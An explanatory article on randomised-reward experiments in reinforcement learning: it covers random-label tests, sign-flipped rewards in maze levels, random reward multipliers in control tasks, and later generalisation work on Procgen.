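# Randomised-reward experiments as a test of memorisation in reinforcement learning

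## What is randomised, and what it means to memorise an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, control robots and, more recently, solve written mathematics problems. An agent that scores highly after training may have learned how its task works, in which case it should also do well in new situations. Or it may have stored facts about the situations it trained in, in which case it will do well only in those situations. Randomised-reward experiments are one way to study this difference. The experimenter replaces, flips, shuffles or moves the reward, during training or afterwards, and records how the agent's behaviour changes.

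### Levels, returns and the generalisation gap

In a small example game, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains some walls, a red ball and a blue ball. The *state* is the positions of the walls, the balls and the agent at a given moment. The *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. After each action the agent receives a *reward* of +1 if it has just reached the red ball, −1 if it has just reached the blue ball, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. An *episode* is one play of the game, which in this example ends when the agent reaches the red ball or has made twenty moves.

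The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps after the first move by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1. An agent that hits the blue ball on its second move and the red ball on its fifth has an undiscounted return of −1 + 1 = 0. With γ = 0.9, its return is −0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about −0.24, because the earlier penalty is discounted less than the later reward.

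A *level* is one version of the game, with its own walls and ball positions. A program generates each level from a *seed*, a number that sets the starting point of a pseudo-random generator, so the same seed always produces the same level. Procgen, a widely used suite of video games, works this way. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard protocol, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels and the experimenter then tests it on levels from the generator's full range.

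Some levels are held back for testing because the training score can't show whether an agent has memorised the levels it trained on. An agent that trains on ten levels can earn a perfect return either by learning how to find the red ball or by memorising a separate route for each level. Much research nonetheless tested agents in exactly the environment in which they had trained. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argue in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that this is risky with simulators. A simulator is a deterministic program whose only source of noise is its initial seed, so a learner that trains long enough on a fixed seed will encounter all the variation that seed can produce. They therefore use different seeds for training and testing.

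The *generalisation gap* puts a number on what the agent loses when the levels are new. Write *R*(π, ℓ) for the average return of policy π on level ℓ. With *N* training levels and *M* unseen levels from the same generator, the gap is

$$
G(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, \ell_i^{\text{train}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R(\pi, \ell_j^{\text{test}}).
$$

An agent that averages 0.95 on its training levels and 0.40 on new ones has a gap of 0.55.

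A small gap can mean that an agent has learned little, since a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues note. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes measuring the return of random play on the same two sets of levels, which takes minutes, and reporting it beside the gap. In the Procgen game Heist, longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not change the return on unseen levels, which random play already matched. The agent's gain was therefore specific to the levels it had practised on, which one could not tell from the gap alone. The return also depends on how a policy picks actions. In Miner, another Procgen game, trained policies scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they drew actions from their own probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable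 action, while random play scored 1.17.

### Three things an agent can store

"Memorisation" in this literature covers at least three different things, and a test that detects one of them can miss another.

An agent can store a *sequence of actions* and play it back regardless of the state. This works in Atari 2600 games because the emulator that runs them is almost always deterministic, so the same moves lead to the same outcome. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) built an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It follows the best run found so far, with an occasional random move in search of a better one. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a standard agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. The researchers then added "sticky actions", which make the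 game repeat the previous action in place of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute fell to 308 points, because a stored sequence stops working once a single move goes wrong, while DQN fell only to 3,123.

Storing a *response to each familiar level* is harder to catch, because the policy does depend on the state. The agent recognises level 17 from its pattern of walls and makes the moves that earned reward there. If it is knocked one square off course, it still has a good move available, because it has practised in that part of the level. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that sticky actions in maze games barely lowered the training scores of agents that failed on new levels. Testing the agent in a situation it hasn't practised exposes this kind of memorisation, and even a slight change can be enough.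 Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a copy of the Atari game Amidar, in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a board. When they started the agent on a board with one segment already filled in, its reward dropped by an order of magnitude, even though that board was closer to completion than the usual one.

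The third possibility is a *reward assignment tied to each level*. Suppose that in level 17, and in a random half of the other levels, the red ball is worth -1 and the blue ball +1. The agent can't tell a ball's value from its appearance, so to score well it has to identify the level and recall which ball earns a point there. The ordinary game has no such assignments to memorise, since red is worth +1 everywhere. The experimenter adds them because no rule learned on some levels could predict them on others.

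### The random-label experiment

The idea of planting unpredictable facts comes from image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on two versions of the same data, one with the true labels and one in which every training image had a label drawn at random from the available classes. They drew the random labels only once, so each image had the same label on every pass through the data. They used the same architecture, optimiser and training settings for both versions.

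They used CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. These are the accuracies of their Inception networks, trained without any of the usual devices against overfitting:

| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
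| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

With random labels, the pictures have no relation to their classes, so a perfect training score means the network has stored the labels one by one. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. In a further experiment, each label was corrupted with probability *p*, with *p* varied from 0 to 1. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every value of *p*, while test error rose steadily towards chance. The networks had evidently learned whatever regularity was left and memorised the exceptions.

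This was awkward for statistical learning theory, which had usually explained a small generalisation gap by the limited flexibility of the model. One measure of flexibility, the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of functions *H* on data points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, is close to a formal version of the experiment:

$$
\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right],
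$$

where each σᵢ is a coin flip, +1 or −1. The value approaches 1 when, for nearly any series of flips, some function in the class matches it, and the theory then sets no useful limit on the gap. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle, networks confined to simple functions ought to have failed visibly on random labels, with a high training error. They did not, and the same networks generalised well from true labels.

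### Being able to memorise and doing it

The experiment does not show that networks also memorise ordinary data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do. They used "memorisation" to mean the way networks behave when they train on noise, and asked whether networks behave the same way on real data.

Networks largely do not memorise real data as they do noise. The team trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real images, the network got the same examples right or wrong across runs, as one would expect if some images fit a common pattern and others do not. With images of pure noise, the differences between examples looked like chance. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set,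 then declined as it fitted the noise. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, hindered the fitting of random labels while barely reducing performance on real ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later studies also find that networks mainly learn patterns early in training and memorise later.

Arpit and colleagues also supply a definition that makes the distinction exact. The *effective capacity* of a training procedure *A* is the set of all functions that it can reach on some dataset:

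$$
EC(A) = \{\, h \mid \exists D \text{ such that } h \in A(D) \,\}.
$$

The word "some" matters here. Randomly labelled data can be fitted only by memorising it, so it reveals only part of this set. It doesn't show which function the same procedure would reach on a dataset with many regularities.

Recent work on language models supports this, though the results are mixed. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings and measured a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, they counted as memorised only what a model retained about its own training passages beyond what a reference model could already predict. Their models memorised such details until they reached capacity, and began to generalise only once the text exceeded it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained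 small networks on division modulo a prime number. Networks with more than enough estimated capacity to store the whole training set generalised straight away. Song and Ye's explanation is that a network of that size needs fewer training passes to learn division than to fit random labels carrying the same amount of information. Models therefore used spare capacity to memorise in one study but not in the other, and measuring capacity would not have predicted the difference.

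The same caution applies to agents. Mastering random rewards shows how much an agent can memorise when no other strategy earns reward, but not how it solved the ordinary version of its task. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents with a large capacity to memorise random mazes generalised well on regular ones.

### From labels to rewards

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau write that the random-label test "does not extend directly" to reinforcement learning, so they randomise the reward instead. This is a substantive change to the test.

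Unlike a label, which gives the right answer for its image, a reward only scores the action the agent took, often many steps later, and the agent has to find out about the other actions itself. Random rewards therefore do not give every state a random correct action, and some of what the agent learns from them may be general. In the grid game with scrambled balls, for example, the agent still has to get round the walls whichever ball is rewarded, and that skill carries over to new levels.

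Then there is the data. Exchanging the labels of a photograph collection leaves the photographs alone, which is why Zhang, Bengio and colleagues could treat their manipulation as purely a change to the data with everything else held still. An agent gathers its own experience. As Witty and colleagues stress, its training data depends on its policy, and the policy depends on the reward. Pay the agent for blue balls and it will spend its episodes near blue balls. Two agents that train under different rewards thus differ in what they have encountered as well as in what they earned for it, and a difference in their final behaviour can come from either. (Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, removes this complication and brings others.)

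The experimenter also has to decide what happens when the agent returns to a situation it has met before. The random labels stayed put, and without that there would have been nothing to memorise. Rewards can stay put or change at every visit. In what follows, the *true reward* is the one that defines the task the experimenter cares about, and a *substitute reward* is anything put in its place. Experimenters have used five main kinds of manipulation:

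| Manipulation | What the experimenter does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random | Draws a reward at random once and keeps it whenever the same situation recurs | Can the agent store rewards that no general rule predicts? |
| Redrawn random | Draws a new random reward every time | What does training do to behaviour when the reward holds nothing stable to learn? |
| Zero or constant | Gives the same reward whatever the agent does | What does the agent do when no action earns more than another? |
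| Negated | Reverses the sign of the true reward | Does behaviour turn round when the reward does? |
| Changed after training | Moves or alters the reward once the agent has learned the task | Does the agent adjust, or carry on as the old reward taught it? |

Of these, only the fixed random reward gives an agent arbitrary facts it could memorise, so it is the closest equivalent to the random label. Both 2018 reward studies used it. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues used the level's seed to determine which objects in a maze had their reward reversed. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau divided the state space of simulated control tasks into regions and gave each region a random reward multiplier that stayed the same for a given seed.

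## Flipping reward signs in maze levels

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues wrote a small maze game for their 2018 study because they could not have controlled how regular the task was in Atari games. They trained agents on it with ordinary rewards and with rewards whose signs they had randomly flipped, and scored every agent on levels it had never played.

### The maze and the learner

Five objects lie on a square grid. A red diamond and a blue diamond are worth +1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt are worth −1 each, and a key is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. If the agent has not taken the key within 200 steps, the episode ends with a timeout penalty of −1. Moving carries no penalty, but each attempt to walk into a wall subtracts 0.01. The highest possible undiscounted return is therefore 2.1, from collecting both diamonds and then the key. An untrained agent usually finishes below zero because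 it runs out of time.

The game has three variants. BASIC is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares. BLOCKS is a 13 by 13 room with eight single-square obstacles in random places. TUNNEL, also 13 by 13, has internal walls that form corridors, so the agent may have to take a long route to an object a few squares away. The level number seeds the generator, which places the walls, the objects and the agent.

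The agents learned with A3C, a standard algorithm at the time. It trains a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of future return (the "critic"), and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Several workers play separate copies of the game in parallel and send updates to one shared set of network weights. Zhang and colleagues used four such workers and added a fifth that played the held-out levels with the latest weights but sent no updates back, which gave them a test curve alongside the training curve throughout training.

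They first left the rewards unchanged and varied the number of training levels from 10 to 10,000. The best agents reached the optimal training return in every case, on all three variants, but their test returns differed widely. In BASIC, agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) averaged −0.1 on new levels after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

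### The flip

To measure how much the agents could memorise, the researchers reversed the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*, independently for each object in each training level. The level number also seeded these random choices, so each level kept the same signs on every visit.

To keep scores comparable, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the best possible return in every level was still 2.1. This was impossible when all five objects had negative rewards, so they discarded those combinations and drew again. They did not flip any rewards in the test levels, where diamonds were always good and bombs always bad.

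At *p* = 0 this is the ordinary game, and at *p* = 0.5 an object's appearance carries no information about its value. Each cell of the table gives the training return, then the test return, for convolutional networks in BASIC.

| Training levels | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
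| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With up to 1,000 levels, the agents did about as well in training on random reward signs as on true ones. With 10,000 levels and *p* = 0.5, their training returns fell to 1.2. The drop was larger in TUNNEL, but training returns there were still well above an untrained agent's.

For each setting, the researchers ran 20 training jobs and averaged the results of the three with the highest training return, because deep reinforcement learning sometimes fails outright from an unlucky starting point. The jobs also differed in their exact network, taken from a short list, and in their learning rate, drawn at random. Picking the best runs is reasonable for testing whether such agents *can* memorise. But the resulting averages show little about how much a typical run memorises, and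 at *p* = 0.5 the selection favours the runs that memorised most, since hardly anything else could raise the training return. The table also gives no measure of spread, so differences of 0.1 deserve little weight.

### The most an agent can earn without memorising

A training return of 1.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent could earn if it stored nothing about individual levels. The paper does not give that figure, so the arithmetic that follows is an illustration, not a result of the study.

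Five objects with two possible signs make 32 combinations, or 31 after discarding the all-negative one. At *p* = 0.5 these are equally likely, so storing the signs of one level takes log₂ 31, or about 4.95 bits. Storing the signs of 10,000 levels takes about 49,500 bits, or roughly six kilobytes.

A simplified version of the game leaves out the rescaling and keeps the all-negative levels. In this version, an agent that cannot tell one level from another can earn an average return of at most 0. At *p* = 0.5, each diamond, bomb or thunderbolt is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, so picking them up makes no difference on average. The key is equally likely to be worth +0.1 or −0.1, and the agent should take it anyway to avoid the timeout penalty. Watching the rewards as they arrive would not help the agent, because it can take each object only once and the sign of one object doesn't predict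 the others. (In other designs an agent can learn the signs within an episode, which considerably changes how the results should be interpreted.) An agent that remembers every sign takes only the positive objects. On average two of the four are positive, so it earns 2.0.

For smaller *p* the forgetful agent can still profit from the averages. It should take the diamonds, leave the bomb and the thunderbolt, and finish with the key. Each of the three objects it takes has its usual sign with probability 1 − *p* and the opposite sign with probability *p*, so the ceiling is

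$$
C(p) = (1 + 1 + 0.1)\,\big[(1-p) - p\big] = 2.1\,(1 - 2p).
$$

| | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling without recognising levels (simplified game) | 2.1 | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Perfect memory of every sign (simplified game) | 2.1 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.0 |
| Training return found, 10,000 levels | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The gap between the first and last rows is the evidence that the agents memorised. At *p* = 0.5 the gap is more than a full point. Including the rescaling and the discarding raises the ceiling there only to about 0.1 for a network that, like the ones tested, sees only the current picture of the maze. At *p* = 0.2 the gap is about 0.3, small enough for the rescaling to matter, so that column is weaker evidence.

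At *p* = 0.5, the test mostly measures whether an agent can reach the key in an unfamiliar maze, so the test return of −0.1 is not further evidence of memorising. The researchers trained the agents on wrong rewards and tested them on right ones. An agent that had memorised nothing would also have failed the test, because it would have had no reason to prefer diamonds to bombs. Whether it has memorised 10,000 levels or none, an agent that picks up objects regardless of their type averages 0.1 on an unflipped level, because the gains and losses cancel and the key adds 0.1. The lower test returns of agents trained on 10 levels, around −0.6, probably come from timeouts.

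The test return is more informative at *p* = 0.2. A diamond is still worth taking in four levels out of five, and an agent that learned this general rule and ignored the exceptions would score 2.1 on the unflipped test. The convolutional agents trained on 10,000 levels scored 1.5. Some of what they learned about particular levels seems to have interfered with the general rule or been learned in its place.

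The ceiling also helps interpret the drop in return from 2.0 with 1,000 levels to 1.2 with 10,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to networks that no longer had the capacity for all the random signs, but the agents with 10,000 levels had still stored at least twice as much information about the signs as those with 1,000. In the simplified game, an agent earns 1.2 if it gets 80% of the signs right. That takes at least 0.28 bits for each of the 40,000 objects other than keys, or about 11,000 bits in all, while the signs of 1,000 levels hold less than 5,000 bits.

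It is also doubtful that the networks were too small. Some of the dense networks had more than a million weights. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, a network that size could store the signs of all 10,000 levels many times over, yet the best dense agents reached only 1.3. The obstacle could have been finding each sign, which requires trying the object, or recognising the level from its picture, which an agent must do before it can use the sign. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found a similar limit with random rewards in simulated control tasks and also called it a lack of capacity.

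### Dense and convolutional networks

The same study compared three kinds of network. A *dense* network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, so it has to learn separately what a diamond looks like in each square. A *convolutional* network slides the same small filters over the whole picture, so what it learns about a diamond in one corner carries over to the others. This suits the ordinary game, where an object's value does not depend on its position, but not the flipped game, where the value depends on the whole layout because only the layout identifies the level.

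The researchers therefore expected convolutional networks to do better on regular levels and dense networks to do better on random levels. They also tried larger convolutional networks, with more layers and up to 512 filters per layer instead of 64. All figures are for BASIC.

| Network | Training return, *p* = 0.5, 10,000 levels | Test return, *p* = 0, 100 levels | Test return, *p* = 0, 1,000 levels | Test return, *p* = 0, 10,000 levels |
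|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Larger convolutional | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The evidence that dense networks memorise better than ordinary convolutional ones is weak, because the averages of three selected runs differ by only 0.1. The evidence on the larger convolutional networks is stronger. They memorised the most random signs and generalised at least as well as the other two on regular levels. If a large capacity to memorise made agents memorise regular levels, these networks should have had the worst test returns in the table.

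Zhang and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends on how well a network's built-in preferences, its *inductive bias*, match the regularities of the task. They admitted that nobody had a formal definition of this match. The sign-flipping experiment shows why one is needed. The dense and ordinary convolutional networks had the same training return on the ordinary game and similar scores on random signs, but they still differed by 0.4 on new levels.

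### Why noise did not expose the memorising agents

In 2018 most researchers tested Atari agents in the same games used for training, and added noise to detect agents that were replaying a memorised sequence. Zhang and colleagues knew that the agents in their mazes were overfitted, and asked whether such noise would detect them too.

The standard example of a sequence-replaying agent was the Brute. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes it as keeping a tree of every history of actions and screens it has encountered, with the reward that followed each. In a deterministic game, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its outcome, so the algorithm can work backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best one and follow it. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Its scores fall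 sharply when sticky actions are used.

The other common form of noise is the *random start*, in which the agent begins the episode in an unusual position. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues preferred sticky actions because the game is still deterministic after a random start, and an agent can exploit that. Random starts were easy to arrange in the mazes. The researchers started the agent on a different square and left the level's walls, objects and rewards unchanged.

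The researchers retested agents trained without noise on their training levels, adding sticky actions, random starts or both. In BASIC, agents trained on 10 levels, or on 1,000 levels with random reward signs, kept high scores under all three forms of noise, although they did badly on new levels. The researchers then varied the stickiness, the probability that the game repeats the previous action, across its full range. Agents trained on 10 levels and agents trained on 10,000 had almost identical curves, although their test returns differed by about 2 points.

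Even a stickiness of 0.99 did little harm. At that setting, the game nearly always executes the action the agent chose one step earlier. This short delay matters little because the right move for the previous square in a maze is usually reasonable for the current one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that repeats the last *executed* action. At 0.99, that version keeps every agent standing still, so good and bad agents both fail.

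Noise during training did not prevent memorisation either. Random starts slightly raised test returns in BASIC, but the agents still learned the random reward signs almost perfectly. Combining random starts with sticky actions made it harder for agents to fit many random levels in BLOCKS. In TUNNEL, the same combination hardly changed training returns and improved test returns, but a large gap between the two remained.

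### What the agents had stored

The researchers also drew the step-by-step paths of individual agents in mazes they considered representative. They say these drawings only supplement the scores, but the drawings are still useful because they distinguish two kinds of memorising that the scores don't.

One agent had trained on 10 ordinary TUNNEL levels. On a training level it collected both diamonds and the key efficiently. Sticky actions sometimes knocked it off its path, but it stepped back and still collected everything. When the researchers started it from a different square of the same maze, it spent all 200 steps in the bottom right corner, repeatedly walking into walls. On a new maze it did much the same in the top left corner. The agent had stored a response to each familiar position and to positions close by, which the researchers call a "soft" lookup table. The table covered the positions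 that sticky actions moved the agent to, a square or so away, but not the new starting square.

Another agent had trained on 1,000 levels with purely random reward signs. In one level, diamonds were worth −1, and the bomb and the thunderbolt were worth +1 each. When started from a new square in that level, the agent found its way round the walls, took the bomb and the thunderbolt, avoided the diamonds and finished with the key. With sticky actions it did the same, except that it slipped onto one diamond. The agent had learned to navigate mazes, which it needed to do to get any reward in 1,000 different ones, and had memorised which objects gave positive reward in each level.

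A random start could therefore expose the first agent but not the second, which had learned to navigate from anywhere but still identified the level by its layout. This also explains why random starts could fail to detect memorisation in BASIC, even in agents trained on 10 levels, and succeed in this TUNNEL example. In BASIC's empty room, a new starting square is seldom far from a familiar path.

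A policy that scores highly on random reward signs may therefore combine a lookup table with a general skill that would carry over to new levels. The return alone does not show how much of the policy is general.

### Later work on generated levels

The 2018 agents were small and A3C is now an old algorithm, so the specific numbers are out of date. Later researchers mostly kept the rewards unchanged and varied the levels, networks and noise. They have confirmed the main warning and revised some of the other conclusions.

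*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) soon confirmed this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin at the far end of the level. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeably even with 16,000, whereas about a thousand had been enough in BASIC. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to 16 games with Procgen, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

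In many Procgen games, the *training* return also rose with the number of levels once there were enough of them, but in the flipped mazes it fell. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues attribute the rise to regularities shared across levels, which let practice on one level help with the next. Random reward signs have no such regularity, so each new level only gives the agent more to memorise.

The same researchers called sticky actions a superficial remedy and showed why in an experiment without random rewards. They trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in an Atari game, and ended each episode at the first failure. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

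The 2018 results gave too pessimistic a view of adding noise during training. In CoinRun, with 500 training levels, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewarded the policy for staying unpredictable. Either change improved results on new levels more than dropout, weight penalties, altered images or batch normalisation did. This is consistent with the maze results, in which noise also raised test returns a little. Noise can therefore be worth using in training even though it is a poor way to detect memorisation. The researchers expected the benefit to vary greatly between games.

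Researchers have also returned to random starts. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues let an agent wander for a random number of steps before each training episode, and trained it only on what came after. On a grid of four connected rooms, with 200 training layouts, this improved results on layouts that the agent could never have reached in training. An agent that instead kept exploring throughout training saw more of the rooms, but it estimated future reward less accurately and did worse on new layouts than the random-start agent.

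*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives a better account of why agents get lost from a new start. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek trained agents in a corridor where a coloured signal at the entrance showed which of two goals would give a reward. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its position tells it where to go and it no longer needs to remember the signal. When a patch of ice was added that slid agents from one path to the other, they went to the wrong goal, although the task had not changed. Position had been a reliable guide only because the agents kept to their usual routes. Something similar may have happened to the agent in the corner of the TUNNEL maze, which had practised mainly along its own successful paths.

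The finding about architecture has held up best. Deeper and wider convolutional networks generalised better in both CoinRun and Procgen. More recent work has focused on the dense layer that remains in most convolutional agents. The widely used Impala network feeds its filters' output into one dense layer with a separate weight for every position in the picture. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) found that this layer held about 84% of the network's weights. It averaged each filter's output over the whole picture before the dense layer, which makes the network less sensitive to where things are. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new Procgen levels than the largest Impala network, with 35% fewer weights. On the easy setting, the two kinds of network had similar scores on the training levels and differed more on new ones, much like the dense and convolutional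 networks of 2018. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the agent, so objects can appear anywhere in the picture. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) found consistent gains from the same change across all 16 games and five image resolutions.

Researchers have also begun to look inside the network for signs that an agent recognises levels, without using random rewards. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that training on a finite set of levels encourages an agent to encode which level it is in and what works best there. An agent might recognise a level by its background, or because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured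 how much information the internal features of Procgen agents contain about the current level, and derived an upper limit on the generalisation gap that rises with that amount.

When Garcin and colleagues gave the actor and critic separate networks, the actor's features contained 20% less information about the level than those of a shared network, and the critic's contained 35% more. This is expected because future return depends on the rest of the level, while the best next move often does not. It also complicates the idea of memorising a level, since an agent may recognise levels mainly in its critic, which predicts reward but never chooses an action. Such information is not always a fault, because they prove that even an ideal policy's features may have to carry some of it.

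Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test levels, even for noisy games, and this has become routine. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, still follows the standard Procgen protocol. The underlying problem persists in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where agents trained in a single fixed environment with PPO, a successor to A3C, performed steadily there but scored low on unseen levels.

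## Random reward multipliers in simulated control tasks

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau designed their "randomized reward test" for tasks without objects, such as diamonds or bombs, whose rewards an experimenter could switch between positive and negative. In simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the state is a short list of numbers for positions, angles and speeds, and the agent receives a reward at almost every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore assigned the random rewards to regions of the state space.

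### How the test works

A seed controls less of the task here than in the maze study. The physics stays the same in every episode, and the seed sets only the starting conditions, such as the exact tilt of the pole or the position of a target. An agent with one training seed always starts the same way, and an agent with 100 seeds has 100 possible starts.

The experimenter builds the substitute reward for a seed as follows:

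1. Choose one state variable, such as the angle of the pole, and divide its range into *k* bins.
2. Select each bin with probability *p*<sub>rand</sub>.
3. For each selected bin, draw a random multiplier between −1 and 1. The other bins keep a multiplier of 1.
4. Keep these multipliers whenever the seed recurs, and draw new ones for every other seed.

If *r*(*x*, *a*) is the true reward for action *a* in state *x*, and *b*(*x*) is the bin that *x* falls in, the agent with seed *s* receives

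$$
\tilde{r}_s(x,a) = m_{s,\,b(x)}\; r(x,a).
$$

The agent trains on this altered reward, and the experimenter then evaluates it on the original one.

If *k* = 3 and one seed has the multipliers 1, −0.4 and 0.7, a step that would normally earn +1 earns one of those three values instead, depending on the angle. The multiplier 0.7 weakens the reward without reversing it. Only half of the random multipliers are negative, so *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1 in this test reverses as many rewards as *p* = 0.5 did in the mazes.

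### The tasks and the results

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used four standard control tasks, all with three bins. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link pendulum until the tip rises above a set height. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, and in Thrower, a robot arm throws a ball at a goal.

| Task | True reward | Variable divided into bins | Training seeds |
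|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | +1 per step until the pole falls | angle of the pole | 1, 10, 100 |
| Acrobot | −1 per step until the tip is high enough | angle of the first link | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Reacher | a penalty for distance from the target and for large actions | angle of the first link | 1, 100 |
| Thrower | a penalty for the ball's distance from the goal and for effort | first number in the observation | 1, 100 |

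Thrower is their main example. They conclude that an agent easily learns the random reward of a single seed. With 100 seeds it can no longer learn all the different multipliers, so it follows whatever remains of the true reward, which disappears entirely at *p*<sub>rand</sub> = 1. The Acrobot comparison is narrower because it only goes up to 10 seeds. Cartpole is the exception, as its agents still do quite well on the original task when all three bins have random multipliers.

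Under the true reward, Thrower agents trained on one seed averaged −101 on new seeds, and agents trained on 100 seeds averaged −50. In Reacher the corresponding scores were −11.3 and −11.4. A Reacher agent trained on one seed therefore learned something that carried over to new seeds, even though agents learn random rewards most easily when trained on one seed.

The researchers also tried "model-based" agents, which had extra outputs to predict the next state and the reward. With the true reward and few seeds, these outputs created a generalisation gap in Reacher and widened the one in Thrower. Such agents would make the randomised test more direct, because an experimenter could compare the predicted rewards with the multipliers bin by bin instead of inferring from behaviour what the agent had stored.

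Another task more closely resembled the random-label experiment. The researchers turned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, into a game in which the agent sees part of an image through a small window, moves the window to reveal more, and names the digit. Each image serves as a seed. They replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and found that a larger network could memorise 10,000 randomly labelled images.

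### What remains of the true reward

As in the mazes, an agent that cannot tell which seed it is playing can respond only to averages across seeds, no matter how much it can store. Those averages alone could explain the results with 100 seeds. The illustrative calculation below, which is not from the paper, assumes that every multiplier between −1 and 1 is equally likely.

A bin keeps its multiplier of 1 with probability 1 − *p*<sub>rand</sub> and otherwise gets a random one that averages 0. The average multiplier is therefore 1 − *p*<sub>rand</sub>. Across *N* seeds, the average in any one bin will differ from this value by chance, with a standard deviation of

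$$
\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{4}{3}\,p_{\text{rand}} - p_{\text{rand}}^2}{N}}.
$$

| *p*<sub>rand</sub> | Average multiplier | Standard deviation, 1 seed | Standard deviation, 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

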